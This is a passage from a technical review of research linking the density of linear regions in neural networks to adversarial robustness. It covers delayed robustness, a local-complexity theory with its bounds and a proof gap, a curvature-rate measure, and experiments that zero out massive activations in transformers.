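In the three-unit network, with an input of 0.5 and $r=0.6$, the points are −0.1 and 1.1. The first two units each switch at a value between these points, so the count is 2. An earlier algorithm from *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) uses a count $C$ of this kind to bound the number of nearby regions by $2^C$, which is 4 here.

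The count is approximate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so 25 directions miss most possible changes, and the layers distort the neighbourhood as it passes through them. On a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the estimate rose and fell during training in the same way as an exact calculation.

The neighbourhood is also very small, with $r$ usually set to 0.005. An attack that can change every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 can move the image a distance of $0.03\sqrt{3072}\approx1.7$, which is over 300 times $r$ if both use the same pixel scale. This mismatch is less worrying because Humayun and colleagues report similar trends at larger radii.

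### Regions move away from the data

Humayun and colleagues tracked this count while training several kinds of network:

- fully connected networks on MNIST
- convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100
- ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet
- a 12-layer GPT-style transformer on Shakespeare's text

They attacked the test examples with projected gradient descent, which runs the search used for worst-case sharpness on the inputs and keeps each input value within $\epsilon$ of the original. They tried six settings of $\epsilon$ from 0.03 to 0.20, with 100 steps for MNIST and 10 for the other datasets. For text, they altered the numerical representations of the characters.

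In most cases, the density near the data fell at first, rose as the network fitted its training examples, and then fell again. Adversarial accuracy rose during this second fall, long after ordinary test accuracy had levelled off. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and was almost as high as ordinary accuracy by 200,000. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness, by analogy with grokking.

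The boundaries between linear regions had gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In one MNIST network, two slices of the input space near the decision boundary contained about 88,000 and 123,000 regions, while two slices of equal area further away contained about 32,000 and 33,000. A classifier's output can change most safely far from the data. But a distribution shift may push inputs towards the decision boundary, where the regions are densest, so we can infer little about those inputs from low density around the original data.

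Projected gradient descent can also make a network look more robust than it is. When a network becomes very confident, the gradient of its loss nearly vanishes, so the attack may fail even though there are misclassified inputs nearby. Humayun and colleagues therefore added AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. Robustness to AutoAttack rose too, so vanishing gradients probably don't fully explain the increase.

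It is harder to establish whether the falling density causes the robustness, because both change with training time. Some evidence comes from batch normalisation, which tends to place region boundaries close to the training data. Adding it raised the density and prevented or greatly delayed the gain in adversarial accuracy. This fits a causal link, but batch normalisation changes much else about training. It is also standard in image networks, so delayed robustness may be uncommon in practice. When Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet dataset, the density kept rising.

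### A theory of region density

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, tried to explain these results. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every unit's threshold, which spreads each boundary into a band. With one input, the density at $x$ is the expected number of breakpoints per unit of length. With more inputs, it is the expected area of boundary per unit of volume. Their local complexity is the average density over the data distribution $p$:

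$$\mathrm{LC}=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\sum_i \mathbb E\Big[\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i\big(z_i(x)\big)\;\mathbb 1_i(x)\Big].$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the input to unit $i$, $\rho_i$ is the probability density of its noisy threshold, and $\mathbb 1_i(x)$ is 1 if the unit can affect the output at $x$ and 0 otherwise. In the three-unit network with $\sigma=0.1$, the density of linear regions is 2.4 at $x=0.9$, close to a breakpoint, but only 0.00003 at $x=0.5$.

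The noise brings back the rescaling problem. At $x=0.2$, the first unit contributes 0.54 to the density. Multiplying its incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but it narrows the band around the breakpoint so much that the contribution falls to nearly zero.

The theory assumes a fully connected ReLU network with a single output and data in a bounded region. It also assumes that the slope changes at every boundary, which is true for almost all parameter values.

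**Total variation.** Patel and Montúfar define the total variation, TV, as the average size of the output's gradient over the data. Their main theorem can be rearranged as

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\frac{C_{\max}}{L\,c}\,\big(\mathrm{LC}+\text{correction terms}\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $c$ depends on the noise. $C_{\max}$ is the most that the layers after any hidden layer can amplify a change. The correction terms allow for units whose inputs are far from their thresholds and for units that cannot affect the output. Low density therefore guarantees a gentle slope only if $C_{\max}$ and the correction terms are small too.

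They connect total variation to robustness for classifiers with a scalar input and a decision boundary where $f(x)=0$. Suppose that $f(\bar x)>\gamma$ and that the data density is at least $c_\epsilon$ everywhere within $\epsilon$ of $\bar x$. To change the decision within that distance, $f$ would have to fall by more than $\gamma$, which would add more than $c_\epsilon\gamma$ to the total variation. So if the total variation is at most $c_\epsilon\gamma$, no adversarial example exists within $\epsilon$ of $\bar x$.

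For example, suppose that 45% of inputs lie between −1 and −0.5, 10% between −0.5 and 0.5, and 45% between 0.5 and 1, spread evenly within each range. One classifier computes $f(x)=x$, with all its breakpoints outside the data. The other outputs −1 below −0.05 and +1 above 0.05, and rises linearly in between. The last column gives the result of testing the guarantee at $\bar x=0.75$ with $\epsilon=0.2$.

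| Classifier | Local complexity (small noise) | Total variation | Largest total variation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 1 | Just under 0.68 |
| Steep ramp | 0.2 | 0.2 | Just under 0.9 |

The ramp has higher local complexity but lower total variation than the straight line, and only the ramp meets the condition. The theorem still holds because the correction terms are large for the straight line. Both classifiers change their decision at zero, so they are equally robust. Neither quantity measures an input's distance from the decision boundary.

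The guarantee is also narrow. When the input has more than one dimension, a network can have a steep strip that contains very little data, so an attack can cross it even when the average slope is low. The guarantee also holds only where the data density is above zero, which excludes natural shifts that take inputs outside the training distribution.

Patel and Montúfar tested the theory on networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. When the initial weights were twice the usual size, local complexity and total variation both fell as adversarial accuracy rose. With initial weights of the usual size, local complexity still fell and adversarial accuracy still rose, but total variation sometimes increased, so lower total variation cannot explain the robustness of those networks. They attribute the increase to growth in $C_{\max}$, and their estimates remained consistent with the bound.

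The representation cost of a function is the smallest parameter norm with which the network could compute it. Patel and Montúfar bound local complexity by a constant times this cost raised to the power of the number of layers. Weight decay should therefore limit the density of linear regions, and networks trained with more weight decay tended to end with lower local complexity. However, Humayun and colleagues found that strong weight decay could delay or remove the fall in density late in training.

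The proof also has a gap. It first uses the norm of the network's actual weights, then replaces it with the smallest norm of any weights that give the same function. That step would be valid only if rescaling the weights left local complexity unchanged, which it does not. The result is safer as a statement about the actual weights. Even then, it connects small weights to robustness only through total variation, so it has the same weaknesses.

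### The curvature rate

Networks with smooth units have no breakpoints, so region density has no exact meaning for them. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) proposes a measure of input-space sharpness for such networks. The curvature rate measures how fast the derivatives of a function with respect to its input grow with their order $n$, as the slope of $\log\|D^nf\|$ against $n$ over the first few orders. For $\sin(5x)$, each derivative is five times as large as the one before, so the curvature rate is $\log 5\approx1.6$.

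Poschl tested it on Two Moons, a task in which a network separates two interlocking crescents of points. He used tanh networks and measured the first four derivatives of the loss at test points near the decision boundary. Across 40 networks trained on clean data, the average error was 3.4% and the average curvature rate was 1.98. Error and curvature rate were not significantly correlated (−0.17).

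With 30% of the training labels wrong, a penalty on the second and third derivatives reduced the curvature rate from 1.59 to 0.94, but test error barely changed, from 32.3% to 32.5%. Without the penalty, the curvature rate rose by about 40% after test error had levelled off. Poschl interprets this rise as overfitting, but it also shows that the curvature rate can change a lot without affecting test error.

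Poschl also pooled 120 results from different levels of label noise and concluded that a higher curvature rate goes with higher error. But the coefficient he reports is negative, which means that a higher curvature rate goes with lower error. Pooling alone could produce a negative coefficient, because the networks trained on clean labels had both higher curvature rates and much lower error. He leaves tests of robustness and distribution shift to future work.

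### Transformers and natural shift

Most transformers use GELU units, which are smooth. Researchers can still count the units whose inputs change sign, but this count may include units that are almost linear across the neighbourhood. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) describes an alternative, the Linear Mapping Number, which extends linear regions to any activation function. Humayun and colleagues used the sign count for their GPT-style model and for a small transformer trained on modular addition, and found the same late fall in the count for both.

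Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, extended this to vision transformers and to Pythia 160M, a small language model trained on general text. They studied massive activations, a few hidden values that grow far larger than the rest. A very large value can push a unit's input far from its threshold, so small changes no longer switch the unit on or off. In all these models, massive activations appeared as region density fell and robustness to AutoAttack rose.

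They then compared zeroing the largest activations with zeroing the same number chosen at random. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Region count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 48 |
| Small vision transformer | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62 |
| Small vision transformer | Random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47 |
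| GPT on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 12 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 12 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

This is better causal evidence than curves that move together during training. But removing the largest activations also cut accuracy sharply, and a damaged network may be less stable for many reasons. A fairer comparison would remove other activations that reduce accuracy by the same amount. Pythia was also already fragile, keeping only 6.6% of its predictions under attack.

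All these robustness tests used deliberate, bounded changes to inputs or their numerical representations, and none used natural shift. Fahradyan and colleagues cite work by Crabbé and colleagues (2024) that connects large activations to accuracy on shifted ImageNet data. If large activations also lower region density, density might be related to robustness to natural shift too. A direct test would measure region density and accuracy under natural shift in the same models.

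Even a positive result would have limits, because models with the same region density can differ in robustness. In the earlier two-feature counterexample, the models $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both linear, so each has a single region covering every input. Their region densities are therefore identical, but only one remains accurate under the shift.
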